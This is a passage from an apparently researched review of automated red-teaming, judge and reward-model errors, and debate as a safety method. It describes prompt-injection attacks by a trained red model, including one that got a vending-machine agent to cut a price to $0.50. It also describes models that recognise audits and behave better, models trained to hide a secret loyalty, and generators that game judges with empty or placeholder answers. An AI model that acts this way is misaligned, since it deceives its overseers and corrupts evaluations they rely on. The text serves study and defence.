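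Hong and colleagues compared this method with plain reinforcement learning, two kinds of prompting, and a method that rewards variety in the target's replies. When the target's task was to continue movie reviews, the curiosity-driven prompts drew about as many toxic replies as prompts from the other reinforcement-learning methods and were clearly more varied. Against two instruction-following models, they drew more toxic replies than any alternative and were again more varied. Hong and colleagues think exploration helped the red model find successful prompts that the other methods missed.

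Simpler remedies worked less well. Sampling the red model's words more randomly increased variety, but by far less. The entropy bonus alone had only a small effect. A larger penalty for departing from the reference model made the prompts more varied but less effective, as Perez and colleagues had found.

The developers of LLaMA2-7b-chat had trained it to avoid toxic replies and reported a toxicity rate of 0% on a standard set of prompts. A red model with only 137 million parameters found 196 prompts whose replies a classifier labeled toxic. In a small pilot, 16 people made a total of 100 attempts to elicit toxic replies, and none of the attempts got a toxicity score above 50%.

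Some of the printed examples weaken this result. One reply, which scored 94% for toxicity, told the user that becoming a doctor was unrealistic because the user was a language model. Another, which scored 51%, said that college football was not a real activity. Both replies are nonsense, and a developer would want to know about them, but few people would call them toxic. The red model had probably found faults in both the target and the scorer.

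### Automated red-teaming and auditing in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, OpenAI was using red-teaming by reinforcement learning as part of training its models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a red model that OpenAI trained with about as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. The red model specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model obeys them. It earns reward for a valid attack that succeeds. The defending models train at the same time and earn reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task.

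In scenarios left out of its training, the red model broke an older OpenAI model 84% of the time, compared with 13% for human attackers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). It also got an AI agent running a real vending machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that the red model has not.

OpenAI then used the red model's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model fails on only 0.05% of the red model's direct prompt injections, those that arrive in a user's message. It did less well on particularly strong attacks and on kinds of task that the developers had kept out of its training, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Searching out failures clearly helped to repair them, but the 0.05% mainly measures how well the model resists attacks from the model it was trained against.

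Repetition is still a problem. In early experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues' red model often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They got more variety by training it against many defenders with different weaknesses, so that no single attack worked on all of them. Tava (2026) measured the narrowing in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, using one defender and rewarding only success. After 24 updates, the attacks for a given goal were about 62% as varied as the untrained attacker's, averaged over three runs. The success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. Variety increased at first in two runs, so a short experiment might have missed the decline.

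Adding a reward for variety does not always solve this. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that such a reward sometimes made attacks more varied and more successful on unfamiliar tasks, but also made training less stable, and some runs collapsed.

Automated auditing looks for a wider range of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such audits, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation, an auditor model acts it out with the target over several turns, and a judge model scores the conversation. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Petri can expose bad behaviour without training the auditor on a reward, so it optimises less heavily against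 the judge's scores than reinforcement learning does.

The argument for finding failures assumes that they would also occur in deployment, which audits don't always establish. Capable models often recognise a test and may behave better because of it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reduced how often Claude models recognised tests by a median of 47%, using more realistic scenarios and a classifier that sends implausible messages back for rewriting. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found that audits for cheating on coding tasks passed for real use of the model 4.6% of the time on average, and 32.8% when the auditor had real instructions, tools and code to work with. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, which is some evidence that the less realistic audits had not been misleading about that behaviour.

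Results also vary with how an audit is set up. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave Petri's auditor extra material, either an outside codebase or records of the target's behaviour on benchmarks. Neither had a consistent effect outside cheating on tasks, but the scored rates of bad behaviour varied substantially across conditions.

### When the generator fools the scorer

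A red-teaming reward can rise because the target did something harmful or because the scorer mistook a harmless reply for a harmful one. A red model that receives only the reward can't tell which happened. This undermines the argument that every failure is worth finding, because some of the failures are the scorer's, and usually nobody plans to deploy the scorer.

The chance that a scorer makes at least one mistake grows with the number of attempts. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent. An attacker who makes 100 attempts against a target that never misbehaves then has a 63% chance of recording at least one false success.

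Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, checked how often scorers go wrong by running eight of them on the same replies from two language models under one automated attack. A human annotator labelled 48 of the 1,040 replies as successful attacks and the other 992 as unsuccessful. The table gives the results for four of the scorers. Refusal matching counts a reply as harmful unless it contains a stock refusal phrase, and the other three are trained classifiers.

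| Scorer | Successes missed, out of 48 | False alarms, out of 992 | Share of flagged replies that were successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | 7 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 22% |

All four scorers had false-positive rates below 5%, but successful attacks were so rare that even a few false alarms made up a large share of what the scorers flagged. The choice of scorer could also change which model looked more vulnerable. It was the older model under the HarmBench classifier and the newer one under OpenAI Moderation, while the human labels showed little difference. Many of OpenAI Moderation's false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons. Most of what the HarmBench classifier missed involved requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. Tava used the HarmBench classifier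 both to reward attacks and to evaluate them, so some of the measured success may reflect what the classifier tends to flag.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reported much worse performance. It compared four scorers with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy was often close to 50% on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. For one scorer and one target, the chance that a harmful reply got a higher score than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 50%. These replies were unusually hard to judge because another automated scorer had already flagged all of them as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals. The result is therefore weak evidence of scorers' accuracy on all replies. But a red model in training searches for replies that a scorer flags, so these difficult cases matter most for its reward.

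The study also found that optimising an attack did not consistently produce replies that human raters judged more harmful. One method, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request and keeps the reply that a scorer rates as most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after a correction for the scorer's false alarms.

Some scorers are more reliable. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on protecting models that process audio, compared a language-model scorer with human annotators on 500 replies. The scorer wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe replies as unsafe and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. Such errors overstate how often attacks succeed, so the scorer is a cautious choice for testing a defence. Using it to train a red model is riskier, because nearly 14% of safe replies would earn reward.

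### Human review and stricter scoring

Perez and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2022 and advised using an inaccurate scorer only to pick out candidates for people or other classifiers to check. Petri likewise passes the most worrying conversations to human reviewers. When Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on a collection of human attacks, the automatic grading recorded one success, but a person who inspected it found that it had been misgraded.

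Human labels have problems too. Most of the practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) trusted human judgement more than automatic scores, but the field lacks standards for choosing annotators and designing reviews. Wan and colleagues relied on one annotator, who could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. They counted fake news as a success only if it was plausible enough to cause harm, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted any reply that showed an intent to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Some of the disagreement between scorers and people therefore comes from different definitions of harm.

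Raising the score a reply needs to count as harmful, in order to prevent false alarms, can make a scorer less accurate. One of Wan and colleagues' scorers rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, the same as the human labels. Counting only scores of 5 lowered the success rate to 1.3% and agreement with the human labels from 0.65 to 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scorer that agreed best, at 0.81, was a language model that answered yes or no according to written criteria. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their criteria, test the scorer on a small set of human labels, and report results from more than one scorer when they compare attacks or models.

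*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests collecting several flagged replies for each request before declaring an attack successful, and multiplying the reported success rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirm. If the reported rate is 80% but people confirm only half of the flagged replies, the corrected rate is 40%. Averaging several scorers helped little because they often made the same mistakes.

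Corrections of this kind improve the published figure, but they come too late to affect what the red model has learned. Wallace and colleagues put some checks into the reward itself. An attack earns nothing if it breaks the rules of the scenario, or if it asks for disallowed help in a way that doesn't resemble a plausible conversation. For some tasks, such as never revealing a PIN, a program can determine whether the target failed, so there is no learned scorer to fool. A program can't do this for offensiveness or deception, where success is a matter of judgement.

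Reviewing flagged replies also can't recover failures that the scorer missed. To measure those, researchers need targets whose faults they already know. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, which it does not admit to when asked. Researchers can then test whether an auditing agent finds the right behaviour. Some tools that worked well alone did not help the agent when it had to decide how to use them. Success also depended heavily on the training method. Models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. A good score on implanted faults may therefore overstate or understate how well an agent would find faults that arose by accident.

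## The case that optimisation mostly finds the judge's errors

A red-teamer can ask a person to check a suspicious result, but during training nobody checks most of the outputs that earn reward, so the generator learns from every mistake the judge makes. Sceptics therefore take a judge's instability as a sign that its score is unreliable. They would subtract the instability from the reward or discard the outputs that cause it, and would never reward a generator for producing more of it. Much of their evidence comes from reward models, judges trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

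### Over-optimising a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model optimises too hard against such a judge. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. They then optimised a language model's answers against a frozen proxy, using the gold model only to check the results.

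They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, keeping the answer with the highest proxy score out of n. With both methods the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original one, the gold score follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

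Here α sets how fast the true gains come at first, and β sets how fast they erode. For best-of-n, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score rises from 0.90 for the best of 10 answers to 1.25 for the best of 1,000, then falls to 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

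Part of the shortfall is ordinary selection for noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score s, the average gold score is

s × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2. But in this model a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold score, so such noise can't explain why the curve turns down. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the proxy trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

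Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not improve the gold score at a given distance, and only had the effect of stopping training early. More data also helps slowly, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theory the largest possible true gain grows roughly as

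√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the divergence from the original model. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 only doubles log M, so it raises the limit by about 41%, and any divergence much beyond log M adds risk without adding benefit. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation.

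### Disagreement with a minus sign

If different reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement should show where the score is untrustworthy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and tried three ways to combine their scores. One was the average and another was the lowest of the five. The third subtracted the variance:

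R = mean(R₁, …, R₅) − λ variance(R₁, …, R₅)

The variance term penalises the same quantity that Pathak and colleagues rewarded their robot arm for seeking. Suppose all five models give answer A a score of 1, while four of them give answer B 0.5 and the fifth gives it 4.5. B has the higher average, 1.3, but its variance is 2.56. With λ = 0.5, B's reward drops to 0.02 and A wins, whereas a generator rewarded for disagreement would choose B.

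Coste and colleagues used a synthetic set-up like the earlier one, but flipped 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement among human raters. With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. Neither the lowest-score rule nor the variance penalty showed any over-optimisation, but the plain average did when labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the first two rules reduced over-optimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty twenty times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

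Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They built 25 reward models for each task by combining five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. This supports the sceptics, because much of the disagreement came from chance differences in training and not from one judge being better than another. Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning, as the generator's answers became fitted to the particular judge that rewarded it.

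Averaging reward models from different pretraining runs helped. On a summarisation task, best-of-n summaries chosen by the ensemble beat the unoptimised model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. But some hacks survived because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. Lists made up roughly 8% of assistant answers in the preference data but about 50% of the trained model's output, and in another task summaries doubled in length. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimising against an ensemble whose members share a bias converges on a policy favoured by that bias.

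Researchers still use disagreement this way. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, with two language models as judges. Each judge rated an answer against a written list of criteria. The disagreement on an answer is

d = (highest rating − lowest rating) / (L − 1)

where L is the top of the rating scale, which starts at 1. On a five-point scale, ratings of 2 and 4 give d = 0.5, and ratings of 3 and 4 give 0.25. With a threshold of 0.3, training would ignore the first answer and keep the second. To ignore an answer, the method replaces its reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group, so that training neither favours nor discourages it.

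In some runs, they also gave less weight to a judge that spread its probability over several ratings. They thus treated one judge's uncertainty, like disagreement between two judges, as a reason to trust a score less.

| Test and judges | All answers kept | Disputed answers dropped | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine), Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.307 | 0.347 | 0.339 |
| HealthBench, DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | 0.364 | 0.339 |
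| GPQA Diamond (science), DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.372 | 0.412 | 0.406 |

All three pairs beat the best single judge only with the filter, although the gain in science was not statistically significant. The filter removed about 5% of the answers in the first row and 24% in the last.

The medical results are less secure than they look. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the score was 0.314 with no filter, 0.273 when the filter removed 2% of answers, 0.330 at 5% and 0.301 at 9%. There is no obvious reason why removing 2% should hurt and removing 5% should help, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the gain. Liu and colleagues also chose the threshold on this sample, which comes from the same benchmark as their main medical results. They warn that the filter could discard an answer on which one judge correctly noticed a safety problem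 that the other missed.

### Which errors a generator finds

A judge may have dozens of flaws, but a generator can exploit only those it comes across. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a generator would exploit first. Their generator was a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to solve mathematics problems. A judge compared each answer with the known solution, and its verdict was the only reward. The gold check was a rule-based program that the generator never saw.

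They studied 14 kinds of empty response that language-model judges sometimes accept as correct, such as stray symbols, the opening words of a solution that never follows, or a bare assertion that the answer is right. For each kind, they calculated its exposure before training:

exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of responses in each training step, p is the share of the generator's responses that are of this kind, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on them. Exposure is therefore the expected number of undeserved rewards that the pattern receives per step at the start of training.

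In one pair of runs, the main candidates were a claim of authority that the answer was correct and a promise of a proof that never came. With 256 responses per step, their exposures in one run were

- claim of authority: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3
- promised proof: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4

The generator claimed authority more than three times as often as it promised a proof, and it exploited the claim of authority first. An audit of the judge alone would identify the promised proof as the greater danger, because the judge accepted it 90% of the time. Exploitation began at step 60, within the window of 44 to 153 steps that Lyu and colleagues had recorded before training.

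The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges. A pattern counted as exploited once wrong but accepted responses of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. The pattern exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest starting frequency in 2.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect it from being exploited. A judge fine-tuned for checking answers scored 97.9% on the generator's normal responses, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from. But on hard problems, the generator exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one, because the fine-tuned judge accepted several of the empty patterns far more often.

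Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, those that the untrained generator had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The reason probably lies in how the training method scales rewards within each group of eight responses. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, an accepted response gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

On hard problems the judges accepted about 20% of responses at first, which gives an accepted response an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, which gives 0.7. So an undeserved reward pushes the generator more than twice as hard when real successes are scarce. The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

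Blocking one known flaw did little to stop the generator from exploiting the judge. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the generator had been exploiting a different pattern and did so again. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that had been exploited first, and the generator switched to another after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any. Exposure's one failure involved a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time, compared with 26% for all responses. The pattern therefore earned hardly more reward than an average response, so training did little to favour it.

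Exposure does not predict what happens later. In six runs across the study, a second pattern began to spread after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Once one exploit fills most of a group, it no longer scores above the group's average, so another pattern can gain only if the judge accepts it even more readily and the generator still produces it occasionally. Early in training, the generator's habits matter as much as the judge's weaknesses, but longer training favours the exploit the judge accepts most often among those the generator still produces.

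These runs don't show how often exploitation happens in normal training. Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns in the generator's fine-tuning data because the untrained generator produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Three comparison runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. But exploitation can happen without planting. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed into very short non-answers that its judge kept accepting.

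### A judge that supplied the missing answer

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, found a stranger exploit while training a 14-billion-parameter generator model to propose research ideas. The generator received a question taken from a published paper. The judge saw the question, the paper's abstract and the generator's proposal, and gave a reward of 1 if the proposal matched the paper's main idea and 0 otherwise.

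The generator learned to submit a template with a placeholder in place of an idea. The judge filled in the placeholder while reasoning about the proposal. Because the judge could see the abstract, the idea it supplied resembled the paper's, and it then credited the generator with the match. The average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the data, rose sharply, and settled close to 1 by the eleventh.

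On a chart, this looks like a model that has suddenly learned its task. Salimi and colleagues discovered the problem by reading samples that had earned full reward, and then changed the judge. On 177 proposals labelled by experts, 15% of the approvals from their earlier single-call judge were wrong. The final version, in which several copies of a model discuss each proposal, made no wrong approvals but recognised only 30% of the good ideas. They had compared more than 50 judging prompts on those same 177 proposals, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

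### Rewarding acceptance and rewarding uncertainty

Defenders of curiosity bonuses and self-generated questions can reply that all these generators were rewarded for winning a judge's approval, not for making a judge uncertain, and that the two rewards favour different flaws. Suppose a judge accepts one empty pattern every time and another half the time. A reward for acceptance would average 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The R-Zero formula for inconsistent answers, applied to the judge's verdicts, would give 0 for the first and 1 for the second. A reward for disagreement would likewise be zero for the overlong summaries that every member of an ensemble liked.

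The reply is right about which errors optimisation finds, but much of the mechanism doesn't depend on approval. Selecting for high scores also selects for noise whenever the score mixes something real with something accidental. If half the variation in a disagreement score comes from real difficulty and half from quirks, and both are normally distributed, then on average half of an unusually high score comes from quirks. The results on reward models from different pretraining runs suggest that the accidental part can be large.

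The reasoning about exposure probably applies here too, though Lyu and colleagues did not test it on uncertainty. A generator would first learn odd wording that it already produces fairly often and that fairly often makes the judges disagree. R-Zero also scores each question against its group's average, so odd wording would stand out most when few questions divide the solver for good reasons.

The downward curve is harder to apply to rewards for disagreement, because it comes from judges that are wrongly confident about unfamiliar outputs, whereas these rewards are given only where the judges' predictions diverge. Such rewards encourage a generator to produce unfamiliar material. That is the purpose of a curiosity bonus, but in a system that writes its own test questions, it may yield only badly posed ones.

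Whether disagreement should be rewarded or penalised depends largely on whether the true label can then be obtained. Query by committee selects disputed examples because it can then get their true labels. Liu and colleagues drop disputed answers because the judges' ratings are the only labels they have. R-Zero has no true labels either, yet it rewards questions that its Solver answers inconsistently.

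## The case that an opponent keeps the judge accurate

When nobody has the true labels, a second generator with the opposite goal may expose the judge's mistakes. In debate, each of the two models earns reward by moving the judge's verdict toward its own side. A false argument that changes the verdict earns reward only if the opponent can't change it back.

Suppose a false argument persuades the judge 90% of the time when nobody replies, and a true one persuades it 70% of the time. A generator rewarded for the judge's approval will learn to use the false argument. If an opponent's replies defeat the false argument four times out of five but never defeat the true one, the false argument wins 18% of debates and the true one still wins 70%, so training favours the truth. The case for debate depends on whether true arguments also win more often than false ones with real opponents and judges.

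### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two debaters play a zero-sum game in which each states an answer to a question, they take turns making short statements, and a judge then picks the winner. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

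In their example, two debaters argue about where a traveller should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may change after every statement, but only the final verdict determines the reward. Irving and colleagues say debate isn't working if new statements still change the judge's opinion at the end. Researchers can check for this by asking the judge's opinion after each statement.

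The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. The proposal also requires debaters of similar ability, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Using the same model for both roles keeps them evenly matched.

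A zero-sum game gives each debater a reason to expose the other's lies. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. But if both debaters were instead rewarded whenever both seemed honest, they could collude by telling lies that agree with each other, because nobody can define honesty precisely enough in advance to prevent it.

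### What a limited judge can decide

The theory of debate comes from computational complexity, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If a model proposes solutions for it to check, it can solve those in NP, which includes puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. With a debate of polynomial length, it can solve those in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

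Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She must also split that total between the two halves of the range, and she gives 41,538 below 500,000 and 36,961 above. At least one of these figures must be wrong. Bob picks the upper half, where the true count is 36,960, and Alice must divide that range in turn. After about 20 steps only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge needs only some additions and this one easy test to prevent Alice from winning with a false total.

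This result assumes that the judge makes no errors and that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Bob, for example, had to know the true count for every range. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and know of no theory that explains why models trained against each other would reach perfect play.

They also ran a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels and then frozen. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until the judge had seen four or six. A tree search with 10,000 trial continuations per move chose the pixels, so the debaters needed no training.

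| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater's wins, liar free to change digit | Honest debater's wins, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the honest debater won an image only if it beat all nine false digits. Requiring the liar to commit to a claim at the start therefore made a large difference.

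Pixels chosen by two opponents were clearly better evidence than random pixels. But the experiment doesn't show how badly an unopposed liar would have misled the judge, because Irving and colleagues did not test one. The debaters also couldn't lie about what a pixel looked like. An opponent can correct the judge's mistake only if the rules let it present the evidence. The liar won most often when it claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest debater couldn't point to an empty space where an 8 would have ink.

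### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob has to know which half of a claim is false, and this proved to be a serious weakness. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that, in tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called these obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can prove that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none and splits the claim in two, saying that no prime factor lies below some number X and none lies above it. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false, but reliably saying which one would amount to factoring the number, which is not practical on existing computers.

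Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. They found obfuscated arguments harder to recognise on questions about physics. To make one, a debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for the sub-claim and then repeats the process. If the answer is false, the debater eventually has many false claims to build on, without knowing which ones they are.

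One debater says a long argument is sound, and the other says it must contain an error somewhere. To the judge, this looks almost the same as a liar attacking an honest argument. If one step in 1,000 is false, a random check has a 0.1% chance of finding it, and the judge would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust only arguments that are small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn them. In the theory, limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces what debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly the class of problems whose answers have a written proof that a fast randomised algorithm can check. The restriction matters in practice because an expert may have good reason to be 90% sure of something without being able to write an argument that a layperson could verify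 step by step.

### Debate with limited computing power

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require Alice to write out the whole argument. Bob reads it and picks one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The work an honest debater must do grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length. The trick with RSA-2048 fails because Alice would have to write out a search through an impossibly large number of candidate factors.

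Human judgements vary, so another version of the protocol has Alice predict them. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study because of a clear flaw in its methods. Alice estimates that three-quarters of human raters would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, the question goes to real raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

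Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long argument. The proof therefore requires that changing the probability of each judgement by at most ε changes the probability of the final result by less than Kε, for some number K. The number of judgements needed grows with K², so an argument twice as sensitive needs four times as many. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires tens of millions of samples of a disputed judgement. The protocol also gives up much of debate's original promise, which was to settle a question without writing out the whole argument.

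*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to examining one part of an argument at a time. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Alice earns reward for getting this right. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

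Suppose Alice supports a claim with ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say without contradiction that the overall claim is false and that each sub-claim has a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true sub-claim, on which Bob is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If Alice splits it into ten more in the same way, the error falls to about one point. Bob wins without finding the flaw, because Alice can't find a large error in Bob's estimates.

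Bob can use the same doubts against a correct argument, so an honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is reversed with probability at most ε, the conclusion is reversed with probability at most ρε. Bob can guard against false arguments whether or not they are stable, so the protocol rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones.

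The guarantee against false arguments holds only on average across questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. The bound on Bob's computation includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims, so with ten sub-claims the factor is already about a billion. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the authors later corrected the error.

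### Rejecting arguments that a few errors would overturn

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, made stability a rule of the game. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, splits the answer into sub-claims and marks each one true or false. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote, must lead from these marks to Alice's answer.
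2. Bob calculates how sensitive the answer is to wrong marks. If the sensitivity is above a set limit, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and Alice must defend it in the same way.
4. After a fixed number of levels, the judge rules on the one sub-claim that remains. Alice wins if the mark on it agrees with the ruling.

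Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a topic support some statistical assumption, and marks 66 of them as supporting it. If her majority claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 marks are wrong. Bob doesn't need to know which marks are wrong. If he picks one of the 66 papers at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of exposing a wrong mark.

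If Alice marks only 50 papers as supporting, a single wrong mark is enough to make the majority claim false, and checking one marked paper at random may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Checking ten different marked papers may raise that chance to only 20%, compared with a 96% chance of finding at least one false mark in the earlier case. Bob can show that the argument based on 50 papers is too sensitive to a single error, and Alice then loses even if all 50 marks are right.

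A sensitive block is any set of sub-claims whose marks would reverse the conclusion if they were all changed together. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that every sensitive block weighs at least 1 in total and the sum of all the weights is as small as possible. That sum is called the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Bob then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the wrongly marked sub-claims form a sensitive block, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

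With 66 papers marked as supporting, the smallest sensitive blocks contain 17 of them. Each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and every other paper gets 0, so ρ = 66/17.

| Argument | Wrong marks needed to overturn it | Sensitivity ρ | Minimum chance that one check catches a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 papers, 66 marked as supporting | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| Majority of 99 papers, 50 marked as supporting | 1 | 50 | 2% |
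| Proof in which all 99 steps must be right | 1 | 99 | 1% |

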